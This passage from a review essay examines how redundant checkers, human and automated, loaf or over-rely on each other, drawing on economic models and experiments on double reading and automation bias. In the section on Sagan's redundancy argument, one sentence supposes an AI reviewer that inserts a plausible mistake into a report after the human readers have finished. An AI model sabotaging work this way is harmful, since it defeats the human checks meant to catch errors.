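The game best describes real checks when one look is enough, everyone gains about equally, and nobody can tell whether someone else has acted. Answering an e-mail to a shared inbox and reporting a fault that several people have noticed both come close. Opening reference 41 fits fairly well, because anyone who reads the paper will see the problem. Searching a mammogram fits badly, because one careful look can easily miss a tumour, so a second look helps. Assigned checkers may also face a penalty for skipping the work, which gives them more reason to act than a bystander has.

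Even Darley and Latané's intercom experiment only partly fits the game, because the chance that somebody helped did not fall as the group grew.

### Free riding when only the result is visible

The volunteer's dilemma treats checking as a yes-or-no choice. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmstrom considered teams whose members choose how much effort to make. The employer sees only what the team produces, so pay can depend only on the total, as Border explains in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*. Each member is paid a share of that total, and the shares have to add up to it.

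Suppose another hour of checking would save the firm £100 and take effort the checker values at £40, so the hour is worth working. If two checkers split the savings equally, each receives £50 for an extra hour of their own checking and will still work it. If three split them, each receives about £33 and will not work it. Dividing the savings unequally does not solve the problem, because giving one checker a larger share leaves less for the others.

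Holmstrom's solution requires someone outside the team who can withhold money. If an escaped error costs the firm £100 and each of the three checkers also loses £100, each has the full loss at stake, but together they lose three times what the firm did. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that this does not generally work when members dislike risk. Among contracts that always pay out the whole total, the one that works most widely is the "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one person when the result is bad. An office seems unlikely to adopt that, since it would punish people who had checked carefully. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) proposes declaring a single person responsible.

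It may be simpler to make each reviewer's work visible. Review software already records who commented and who approved, but a reviewer who looked and found nothing leaves the same record as one who never looked. Seeding the work with known errors helps, because it shows which of them each reviewer missed.

Economists have found a similar problem in juries. According to Oxford University Press (2008), Kaushik Mukhopadhaya showed in 2003 that, under plausible conditions, twelve jurors make worse decisions than six, and a single juror may be best. Listening closely is tiring, and a juror's vote changes a majority verdict only when the others are evenly split. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the others split evenly 42% of the time in a jury of three but only 10% of the time in a jury of eleven, so jurors have less reason to listen in the larger jury. The decline in accuracy assumes that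 all jurors behave alike. If they settle into a pattern where some listen and others don't, a larger jury need not be less accurate, though it wastes more people's time.

The temptation to relax is stronger in a review than on a jury because one objection can be enough. A checker's effort makes a difference only if everyone else misses the error. If each colleague independently catches 70% of errors, this happens for 30% of errors with one colleague, 9% with two, and less than 1% with four.

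### Why a better machine can reduce human effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analysed the same temptation for one person working with an AI. In their model, an organisation has to choose a project, and both the person and the AI may discover which project is good. The person is more likely to discover it if they work harder, but this effort helps only when the AI fails, so the person works less as the AI gets better. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

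With the simplest cost of effort they consider, and with the AI making the final decision, the person's chance of success is proportional to 1 − *a*, where *a* is the AI's chance of success. A reader who caught 70% of errors alone would catch 42% beside a tool that catches 40%, and together they would catch only 65%. To match the original 70% with that tool, the reader would have to catch 50%. Under the same assumptions, the two would do better than the reader alone only if the tool caught more than 57%.

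These figures rest on an assumption about how strongly people respond to incentives. If effort falls only slightly as the AI improves, Athey and colleagues find that a better AI is always worth having. If effort falls a lot, an organisation may do better with a less reliable AI than it could build. It may even do better with one biased towards choices the person dislikes, because the person will work harder to avoid them. The model also leaves out other uses for the saved effort. A colleague who no longer checks the format of sixty references might use the time to open some of them, so the tool could indirectly help catch errors it misses.

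In the model, people work harder when they have the final say, because they can choose the project they prefer over the one the AI prefers. This only weakly supports keeping a human in charge of an error check, because the reader hardly cares who caught an error once it has been caught. If the reader is equally happy with either outcome, the model predicts the same effort whoever has the final say.

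### Sagan's argument about redundancy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. His argument goes further than the free-riding models because it considers harm that the new guards cause, as well as reduced effort by the existing ones.

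Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three mechanisms as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. A common-mode error defeats several safeguards at once. An extra guard who secretly works for the attackers could cause one, and so could an AI reviewer that can edit a report and inserts a plausible mistake after the human readers have finished. Social shirking is the loafing and diffusion of responsibility already described. Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the safeguards seem strong, as when an analyst submits a rougher draft because three readers will see it.

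Overcompensation is easy to overlook because it changes the number of errors in the work without changing any catch rate. If a second independent reader cuts the escaped share from 30% to 9%, the analyst would have to make more than three times as many errors to cancel the gain. A weaker team has much less margin. If a tool catches 40% of errors and the reader now catches 60%, the escaped share is 24%, and a 25% increase in errors cancels the gain.

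In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn accepts that these effects are real and adds others, such as guards no longer believing they are valued members of a team. Interviews suggested that some of this had happened at American plants after regulators ordered more security. But Bunn points out, as Sagan acknowledged, that the argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought. It does not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

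Ghaffarzadegan tested the argument by adding guards to a simulation of a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that the mechanisms can make a system worse, but not how strong they are in a real plant or office. For most checking, Bunn seems right that Sagan has identified drawbacks to measure, and that they will sometimes be smaller than the gain.

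### Predictions that experiments can test

To find out whether a machine has taken a team past the break-even point, an experimenter needs to measure how many errors people catch alone, how many they catch when working with the machine, and how many both miss. Each measurement should use similar material and cover each type of error separately. Many comparisons report only the total the team catches. If the machine is good, that total can be high even when people are making much less effort, and it is a poor guide to what will happen to the errors the machine can't find.

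The incentive models predict that people will look at less of the work when they know another checker is reliable, and more when they learn the checker is poor. The models don't predict the result of Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment, because in them people relax to save effort, and the people working after the robot saved hardly any. An experiment that measures both how much people look at and how many defects they find can distinguish looking less from looking but missing defects.

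The models also imply different remedies. In the volunteer's dilemma, naming one reader should be enough to get reference 41 opened, even if nobody measures how well that reader works. In Holmstrom's model, naming a reader changes nothing unless pay or evaluation depends on it, but making visible the errors each person catches should increase effort even when nobody has a special duty. An experimenter could test these predictions by varying the naming and the visibility separately.

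Two of the models imply that as a poor tool improves, it may let more errors through at first, and fewer only after further improvement. To detect this pattern, an experiment would need to compare at least a weak, a middling and a strong tool, rather than one tool with no tool, and participants would need to know how good each tool is.

*Errors in visual search* describes a way to test for correlated misses, even with a single person, by showing the same displays twice. The share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates if the person misses targets at random, and the smaller of the two rates if the person always overlooks the same ones. Making the same comparison between a person and a machine, before and after the person has seen the machine's marks, would show whether the person has begun to miss what the machine misses.

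## Experiments with two people checking in turn

If the incentive models are right, a person who checks work after a reliable colleague should look less closely than someone who checks it alone. Only a few laboratory experiments have tested this directly. The far more extensive research on social loafing in general gives some idea of how large an effect to expect.

### How much people loaf in groups

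Drawing on *Social loafing*, a 1993 meta-analysis by Karau and Williams, Cymek describes the typical loafing effect as "rather moderate". People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual work, when their partner performs well, and when their own contribution repeats somebody else's. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, for example, people who monitored an automated system in pairs each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, but not when they expected individual feedback.

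Two people who check the same work duplicate each other's effort by design. Whether the other conditions on the list apply depends on what each checker can see. In an unblinded sequence, the second checker can judge the first one's findings, which should keep the first checker working. Often nobody judges the second checker in the same way, so if the first checker's findings are good, the second has all the listed reasons to relax. If the first checker's findings are hidden from the second, the second can no longer judge the first checker's work or learn how good it is.

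Newer research casts doubt on whether loafing is the normal result of working in a group. Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), in *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, collected 622 comparisons of people's effort alone and in teams, and found no overall effect of teamwork. People worked harder in some teams than alone and less hard in others, depending on whether the team could do without their contribution, whether they could compare themselves with their teammates, and whether anyone could evaluate them. Whether the team was temporary made no detectable difference, which is reassuring because checking experiments often pair strangers.

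Torka and colleagues also found that people who worked harder in a team reported doing so, but people who worked less hard did not report working less.

Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues (2022), in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, argue that psychologists came to see loafing as almost inevitable partly because they studied it mainly in laboratories. They review field studies and written-scenario studies in which people often worked harder in groups than alone. These studies concern group work in general, so they don't settle how a second reviewer treats a report that someone else has already approved.

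### Following a good partner or a poor one

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, compared people who checked a document alone with people who checked it after somebody else. According to Cymek's summary, those who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time on the document and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable checker did neither. The manager in the report example, who relied on a colleague's approval, was in much the same position as those who followed the highly reliable checker.

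In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied inspectors who look for hidden flaws in materials without damaging them. Participants searched ultrasonic images of a copper component for cracks, pores and similar defects. In one experiment, participants who believed a second inspector would repeat their work tried as hard as those working alone.

In another experiment, every participant was a second inspector who could see what a first inspector had found. Bertović told half of them that the first inspector was highly experienced, expecting them to relax. They did not. Bertović reports that they performed better, although Cymek reports no difference in the number of defects found in the same experiment. The first inspector had found only 66% of the defects, and Cymek suggests that seeing a partner's mistakes influenced participants more than hearing about the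 partner's experience.

That seems plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of loafing. Both groups had a partner, so comparing them could not show whether both worked less hard than they would have alone. The experiment does suggest that the effect of a reputation wears off once the second checker can see the actual work, because a reviewer who keeps finding mistakes in an expert's pages has a reason to keep looking.

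### Checking while doing other work

In most offices, people review documents between other jobs. Cymek and Manzey (2022) imitated this in *Sequential human redundancy* by giving participants three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant. One task was to check product quality, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair.

When the second checkers could not see the first checkers' verdicts, neither group reduced its effort. When the second checkers could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, they made far fewer checks and found fewer defects than people working alone. The first checkers in this version kept up their effort, as one would expect of people who knew somebody would see their results.

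The second checkers in this experiment spent less time on checking, but they did not put more effort into the parallel task for which they alone were responsible, and the time saved had no other visible benefit. If they had moved their effort from work a good colleague had already done to work nobody else would do, that might have been reasonable, and the organisation might have gained from it.

The second checkers' loafing reduced the benefit of adding them, but in both versions the two checkers together still examined more products and found more defects than one person alone.

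### Searching without seeing the partner's marks

Cymek (2024) then removed the competing tasks. In two experiments, people searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and ignored the letter F, which stood for harmless tissue that looks similar. The images were blurred except inside a small rectangle that followed the mouse, where they gradually sharpened. This let the computer record how much of each image people uncovered and how long they took.

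Only 32 of the images contained a target, and there were 36 targets in all. The frame around each set of four images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36 to add some time pressure, but people could search for as long as they liked.

The first experiment was blinded and had 60 participants, of whom 20 worked alone, 19 were first checkers and 21 were second checkers. To make the partnerships convincing, Cymek had partners log in together, showed a flashing icon when files supposedly passed between them, and made second checkers wait about eight minutes for the first batch. Cymek also told both partners that neither would see the other's results and that only their combined performance counted, which should have encouraged loafing.

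People working alone, first checkers and second checkers all uncovered between 87% and 90% of the image area and took about the same time. Area alone would be weak evidence, as Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment showed, but here people checking in turn did not find a smaller share of the targets either. People working alone found 39.8%, first checkers 49.7% and second checkers 45.6%. Differences of that size between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

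Cymek then paired the results of first and second checkers, and counted a target as found if either had marked it. The pairs found 70.9% of the targets. They also raised 3.0 false alarms (marks on something that was not a target) over the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people alone.

Pairs spent a total of 15.3 seconds on each image, while people working alone spent 8.0. No group searched alone for 15 seconds per image, so some of the pairs' advantage may have come from the extra time rather than from a second person. Cymek thinks people would probably have found more targets under less time pressure. A firm paying for two hours of checking would want to know whether a second reader would find more in the second hour than the first reader would.

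### What two independent checkers would find

Cymek compares the pairs with the share of targets that two independent people would find if each did as well as a person working alone. The paper reports this share as 64.9%, but its formula gives 63.7%. People working alone missed an average of 5.42 of every nine targets, so two of them would both miss (5.42/9)², or 36.3%, of the targets. The error is small, and the pairs found a larger share than either figure.

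The pairs beat the benchmark because the first and second checkers each found slightly more targets than the people working alone, which may have been luck. Two independent people with the checkers' catch rates would find about 72.6% of the targets, a little more than the 70.9% that the pairs found, so the result is not evidence that working in a pair made the two searches complement each other.

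If both members of a pair were equally good, loafing would have had to cut each one's catch rate from 39.8% to about 22% before the pair did no better than one person alone.

### Searching with the partner's marks on show

The second experiment was unblinded and had 57 participants, 19 in each group. Second checkers saw marks that they believed their partner had made, but Cymek had scripted them. In the first 240 images, the marks covered every target and included no false alarms. The last 80 images had no marks, as if the partner had become tired or distracted, which left nine targets unmarked.

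| | Alone | First checker | Second checker | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found | 39.8% | 49.7% | 45.6% | 70.9% |
| Unblinded: targets found in the last 80 images | 35.7% | 44.4% | 33.9% | 67.3% |
| Unblinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Unblinded: false alarms over 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second checkers spent about a fifth less time on each image than first checkers, a significant difference. But a test for loafing has to compare checkers with people working alone, who took 7.6 seconds per image. Neither first nor second checkers differed significantly from people working alone in time spent or targets found. About two thirds of the gap between the partners arose because first checkers took longer than people working alone, perhaps because they knew somebody would see their marks.

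The second checkers raised significantly fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. They seem to have wanted stronger evidence before adding a mark, which is understandable because their partner had marked every target in the previous 240 images. They did not find significantly fewer of the unmarked targets, though the same caution could make a reviewer hesitate to report a real error that a trusted colleague had missed.

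On a seven-point scale, second checkers agreed somewhat less than first checkers that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.2 against 6.1), a difference just short of statistical significance. Cymek takes this as a sign that the second checkers had deliberately adopted a "quick-check mentality". If so, they were more aware of reducing their effort than most people who did so in Torka and colleagues' meta-analysis.

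The large drop in effort occurred in the chemical plant experiment, although Cymek had reason to expect more loafing in the image experiment. A mark on an image showed exactly where the partner had found something, so the second checker could verify that spot and skim the rest. In the plant, an alert gave no location, so verifying it meant going through all of a product's readings. The competing tasks may explain why the large drop occurred in the plant, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

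### Pairs who never worked together

None of the participants in Cymek's two image experiments had a real partner. Their computers were not connected, and the pairs existed only in the analysis. This matters little for the blinded experiment, because real blinded partners would not have seen each other's work either. But it means that the partners were strangers of similar skill who would never meet again. A junior analyst who checks a director's work, or two colleagues who have checked each other's reports for years, might behave differently.

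The pairing is a bigger problem in the unblinded experiment, because Cymek combined second checkers who had seen a perfect partner with real first checkers who found fewer than half of the targets. In a real pair, the second checker would soon have noticed how much the first was missing and might have searched harder to make up for it, which Cymek recommends testing. The pairs' 67.3% may therefore not reflect how real pairs would perform.

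The false alarms have a similar problem. Second checkers could remove marks they disagreed with, but the scripted marks were never wrong. Cymek then counted both partners' false alarms. A real second checker might have removed some of the first one's 3.8 false alarms, so the pair's total of 4.3 is probably too high.

The samples were also small. Cymek calculated for the first experiment that groups of this size can reliably reveal only large differences, but the effect of loafing is usually moderate. In the blinded experiment, checkers in pairs found more than people working alone, so there is no sign of a loss. In the unblinded experiment, second checkers spent 8% less time than people working alone, and it is impossible to tell whether that was mild loafing or chance.

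In *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips tested the same people alone and in pairs, which avoided one source of chance. The participants, who were not radiologists, looked through 1,000 real mammogram images. The researchers had inserted a tumour into 20 of them. In one version, 24 people worked in separate rooms throughout. Before one session, each person learned that nobody else would view the images. Before the other, each learned that somebody else would also view them and that the researchers would combine their answers.

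People working alone missed some of the tumours, but after participants had corrected their accidental responses, at least one member of each pair found every tumour. Response times did not differ significantly between the two sessions, so knowing that somebody else was looking does not seem to have made people hurry. However, people could easily recognise a tumour once they looked straight at it, and few errors in a report are that easy to recognise.

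In another version, two people sat at the same screen and agreed on each answer. Both arrangements reduced misses. Searching together made people better at telling tumours from ordinary tissue, while pairs in separate rooms missed fewer because an alarm from either person counted, which made the pair more likely to report a tumour. Two checkers who can't see each other's answers gain in the same way, so their false alarms tend to add up along with their finds.

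### When to hide the first checker's findings

The case for blinding is strongest when the second checker has other work to do and the first checker is good. Both conditions held in the unblinded version of Cymek and Manzey's experiment, which showed the clearest loafing of these studies. When Cymek's pairs had only a single task, they found about as many targets in the last 80 images whether blinded (70.2%) or not (67.3%). But those figures come from separate experiments, and Cymek did not randomly assign people to be blinded or unblinded.

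If the first checker is poor, blinding the second checker to the first's findings may even do harm, because it hides the mistakes that would prompt the second to work harder. Showing the findings can also help people learn. Cymek suggests placing trainee screeners second, after a fairly good but imperfect colleague. They would learn what to look for from the colleague's marks, and see from the colleague's misses that their own search matters.

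Blinding also takes time. A second checker who can't see the first one's findings has to find every error again, including the obvious ones, and then somebody has to compare the two lists and settle the disagreements. If the colleague in the report example hadn't seen the AI checker's comments, they would have had no reason to assume the references were sound, but they would have spent part of the hour finding the missing year and the misspelt name again.

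The number of false alarms a second person adds for each extra error found depends on how rare the errors are. In Cymek's blinded experiment, where a tenth of the images contained a target, a pair found about 11 more targets than a person alone and raised 1.4 more false alarms. If only four in every 1,000 images had contained a target, and people had found targets and raised false alarms at the same rates, a pair would have found about 1.2 more targets per 1,000 images and raised 4.4 more false alarms. Those rates would probably change, though, because people tend to report targets less readily when targets are rare. Several extra false alarms may still be worth accepting to catch a missed tumour, but probably not to catch a misspelt name in a reference.

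## Experiments with a machine among the checkers

A reviewer who shares a task with a colleague and an AI tool might relax because of either one. The closest laboratory version is a simulated control room where two people monitor the same automated system.

### Two people watching one automated system

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. An automated system reported the state of one reaction chamber after another, for example that the temperature was too high, and announced what it would do. To verify a report, participants had to open two raw readings, starting within a few seconds. They also had to work the valves of a cooling system and do sums to order chemicals.

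Some participants believed they alone were monitoring the automation. Others believed the person at the next desk was monitoring it too, and that both would get credit for any error either of them caught. Out of 144 reports, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, while people with a partner fully checked 85, about a quarter fewer. The gap grew over the session because people working alone began to check slightly more and people with partners slightly less. Both groups said they were equally motivated, so a survey would not have revealed the difference.

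Each pair checked an average of 125 reports, counting every report that at least one member checked. This was not significantly more than the 112 that one person checked, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person. But the difference is 11%, and an experiment this small could easily miss a real gain of that size. The automation also never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

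The two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures for people to find. When pairs expected only their joint performance to count, each member found a quarter fewer failures, and the pair together did no better than one person.

The lack of a detectable gain from a second person is a worse result than a 25% drop in each person's detection rate would suggest. If someone finds 70% of failures alone and 25% fewer in a pair, each member of the pair finds 52.5%, and together they should find 77% if they miss failures independently. Under the same assumption, the drop cancels the second person's contribution only if one person alone finds at least 89%. The people working alone may have been that thorough, since in earlier versions of the task they checked so much that a pair could hardly have improved on them. Otherwise, the partners may have tended to miss the same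 failures, or the experiments may have been too small to detect the gain. If thoroughness is the explanation, a second person would be more useful for errors that one careful person often misses.

Pairs who expected individual feedback after the experiment showed no such drop, so two people had an advantage over one. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had earlier found a similar effect in 46 people. Having a partner made people check less and miss more of the automation's unexpected failures, and expecting individual feedback reduced this effect.

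The promise of feedback made each person's work visible without changing anyone's duties, which suggests that the cause was loafing rather than uncertainty about whose job it was. This also fits Holmstrom's model, which predicts that people will work harder once others can see what each of them contributes. However, in the 2018 experiments only people in pairs were promised feedback, and the same promise might also have made people working alone check more. The participants also worked for only one session, expecting feedback they had not yet received. Reviewers who never receive feedback on their own catch rate will probably stop expecting it.

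### Two-person flight crews

Aviation researchers asked a similar question about pilots who rely on automated warnings. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

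The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (89 against 84), because the aid was right about most of them. A manager who looked only at the total would conclude that the aid had improved the checking and would not notice that people had become much worse at catching what it missed.

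Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, all with the aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.9 of the unannounced events and followed 3.3 of the wrong instructions. Working in a pair made no significant difference to either result. If one student misses about 31% of the unannounced events, two students working independently should both miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

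These pairs were not really two independent checkers, though. The co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to do as well as helping to watch the instruments, and only the pilots could press the buttons. Skitka did not measure how often anyone looked at the gauges, so the co-pilots may have been loafing or just busy. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and others, is the journal article on this experiment. A parallel study found that professional pilots in two-person crews made the same kinds of mistakes, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

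The crew experiment also tested some simple remedies. Telling students that they must verify every instruction from the aid made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining how people come to rely too much on such aids did help, as students who had this training followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the ordinary training. But none of these remedies made students better at noticing events that the aid had failed to announce. The tool in the report example made the same kind of omission when it did not flag reference 41. These results are discouraging for a firm whose policy is simply that staff must verify all AI output.

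### One person inspecting after a robot

The circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues removed the second person and the competing tasks. Forty-two students inspected 320 images of boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Those who worked after the robot first watched its arm move over a tray of boards as if photographing them, but the researchers had prepared its marks in advance. The marks covered all 72 defects on the first 240 boards and 19 of the 24 on the last 80.

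People working after the robot found fewer of the five unmarked defects than people working alone (3.3 against 4.2), even though they searched for as long and uncovered as much. Both groups also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people looked without taking in what they saw, and cite a study in which most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong. In another study, people using an automated aid opened the information that would have revealed its error, but they missed the error and could not say afterwards what the information was.

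The rarity of unmarked defects might also explain why people working with the robot did worse. People working alone had to find 24 defects in every 80 boards. Those working with the robot had seen 240 boards with no unmarked defects, and then had only five to find in the last 80. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so they might have done worse even without thinking of the robot as a partner or trusting it too much. An experimenter could test this by giving people working alone a set of boards with equally few defects.

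The evidence for the difference is also fairly weak. The experiment used five defects and about 20 people in each group. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers had predicted that people working after the robot would do worse, which is a reason to use a one-sided test, but the result needs replication. Scores varied much more among people working after the robot, so the average loss of one defect may combine people who were hardly affected with others who missed most of the five.

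Even if the loss is real, the person and the robot together found about 94 of the 96 defects (98%), assuming participants left the robot's correct marks in place, while people working alone found about 80%. A factory would be right to use such a robot unless the defects it missed were much more dangerous than the rest.

This experiment does not show whether the cause was social loafing or automation complacency. The robot was both a partner and highly reliable, so both explanations predict the same result. No group received the same marks from a human colleague or worked after a less reliable robot. Even with those groups, it might be impossible to separate the two explanations, because people also loaf more when a human partner performs well.

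### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an algorithm

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and then gave a grade of their own. To isolate the effect of a machine, the experiment varied only whether the first grade was said to come from a colleague or an algorithm. A list beside the exercise stated which of its five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out.

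Some teachers graded work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh, while others graded work with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away.

| Grade of 5 was | Average distance from fair grade, colleague's label | Average distance, algorithm's label | Adjusted difference |
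|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 more with the algorithm |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | 0.11 less, not significant |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. The raw averages differ by about 14%, or 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location. When the grade was too lenient, the algorithm label made no detectable difference. The estimate for lenient grades is imprecise and alone doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

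The label had only a small effect. When the harsh grade was labeled as a colleague's, teachers' own grades were 1.4 points from the fair one on average, and the algorithm's label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Some of the 1.4 points may come from seeing any earlier grade at all. However, every group saw one, so some of the gap may just reflect how these teachers grade. For example, some may take off more than two points for a wrong answer.

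Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh grades stand because they thought the algorithm was competent and, to a lesser extent, responsible for its decisions. This explanation is less certain than the effect. Teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grade, and they thought the human grader was more able than the algorithm, even when the grade was harsh. The effect seemed stronger among younger teachers and those more confident with technology, but the estimates for different groups overlap too much to be sure.

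The teachers did not have to search for an error, so this experiment tested a later stage of checking than the circuit-board experiment did. A reviewer has to notice a problem and then be willing to overrule whoever approved the work. Some reviewers may notice the problem but be unwilling to overrule the approval, particularly when accepting the tool's verdict looks like the stricter choice.

People can also give a machine too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, when the two overlapped. So a reviewer who agrees with an AI tool may take the agreement as stronger confirmation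 than it is, even if they don't trust the tool much.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people relax because a machine is good, they should work harder beside a worse one. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview. The recruiters had to judge the applicants only on mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international survey of adult skills. They received their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

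Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, 85% of the time or almost always, and their instructions stated its accuracy. The first 12 applicants were for practice, and recruiters with an AI could try it out on the last eight of these, with feedback after each decision. Dell'Acqua analysed the decisions on the other 32 applicants, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

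Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with a 75% accurate AI spent nine or ten seconds longer, an increase of nearly half, while those with an 85% accurate AI did not differ significantly from those without AI. This suggests that the weaker AI made people spend more time, although the result is often taken to mean that the better AI made them lazy.

The simple incentive model discussed earlier doesn't predict this. In that model, even a weak AI makes a person's effort a little less worthwhile, so people should spend less time reviewing when they have the 75% AI than when they have no AI. Perhaps the recruiters spent the extra seconds deciding whether to believe the AI. They had to click on each section of an application to open it, and the number of clicks did not differ significantly between the groups. So the recruiters with the weaker AI seem to have thought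 longer about roughly the same amount of information.

The effect on the quality of decisions was less clear. Recruiters without AI made the right choice 72.3% of the time, compared with about 74.5% for those with the 85% AI and 75.5% for those with the 75% AI. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Most of the benefit of the weaker AI came from the more experienced recruiters.

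Dell'Acqua concludes that an organisation may sometimes do better with a lower-quality AI, but these results are a poor reason to buy one. If recruiters had accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI, they would have been right about 85% of the time, over ten percentage points more often than they were. They must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which doesn't look like inattention. For this task, the employer would have done best to let the better AI decide alone. That would not help a firm whose reviewers are there to catch errors that the AI can't find.

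### Varying the people and the machine separately

None of these checking experiments varied both the number of people and the presence of a machine. In the control-room experiments and Skitka's crew experiment, everybody had the automation, and the researchers varied whether people had a partner. The circuit-board and recruiter experiments varied the machine, but each person worked without a human partner.

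Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an AI agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker and better text, while teams of two people produced better images. However, the teams were creating new work rather than checking finished work, and the comparison did not include two people working with an AI.

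To find out how the two influences combine, an experimenter would need at least four groups: one person and two people, each with and without the same AI. Suppose a reader working alone catches 70% of unsupported citations, and 60% when using a tool that misses all of them. If adding a second reader reduces each one's catch rate by another quarter, as in the 2018 control-room experiments, each catches 45%. Together they catch about 70%, the same as one reader without the tool. If people who already rely on the tool don't relax further when a colleague joins them, each still catches 60%, and together they catch 84%. We can't tell from the existing experiments which outcome is more likely.

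Such an experiment should also use the kind of output reviewers now receive. The aids in the checking experiments marked a spot, announced an event or recommended a decision, but a language model can write a paragraph explaining why a passage is sound. That explanation might give the reader something specific to check, or it might just be more persuasive. The order of checking needs testing too, because none of these experiments put the machine last, after people who knew it would check the work.

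The manager in the report example read the report after both a tool and a colleague had checked it, which is another untested position. An experimenter could give managers the same AI-checked report, with a colleague's approval attached to half the copies, and count how many managers in each group open the references.

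## Experiments on whether people feel less responsible beside a machine

The experiments described above measured what people looked at and what they found. Other studies have tested whether people feel less responsible when a machine could do the same job, which might explain why a reader leaves a source unopened. Psychologists have measured this feeling in several ways, and some results seem to conflict.

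### Asking people how responsible they feel

The simplest method is to ask people, after each round of a task, how much control they had over the outcome or how responsible they feel for it. Researchers also describe a mistake and ask who was responsible. Participants either rate each party separately or use a slider to divide the responsibility between two parties.

One person can give different answers to these questions. A colleague with one hour to check sixty references may feel little control over whether a bad citation gets through, yet feel strongly obliged to look for one. The slider can also miss a drop in felt responsibility, because two people who both feel less responsible than they would alone may still split the responsibility equally.

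El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022), in *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, analysed the choices of 40 people who chose between gambles alone, in a pair or in a group of five, or had somebody else choose for them. Participants rated their responsibility, sometimes before they knew the outcome and sometimes after. They felt less responsible in a team than alone, though in teams they claimed more responsibility when the outcome was good. The lower ratings were partly accurate, because only one person's choice counted in a pair and the majority decided in a group.

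People may even seek out shared responsibility. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* (El Zein and Bahrami, 2020) reports two experiments, with 125 and 496 participants, in which people chose between playing a lottery alone and voting in a group. The worse their latest outcome, the more they switched from playing alone to joining the group. An employee who asks for one more reviewer may want protection from blame as well as a better check.

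### Judging the gap between an act and its effect

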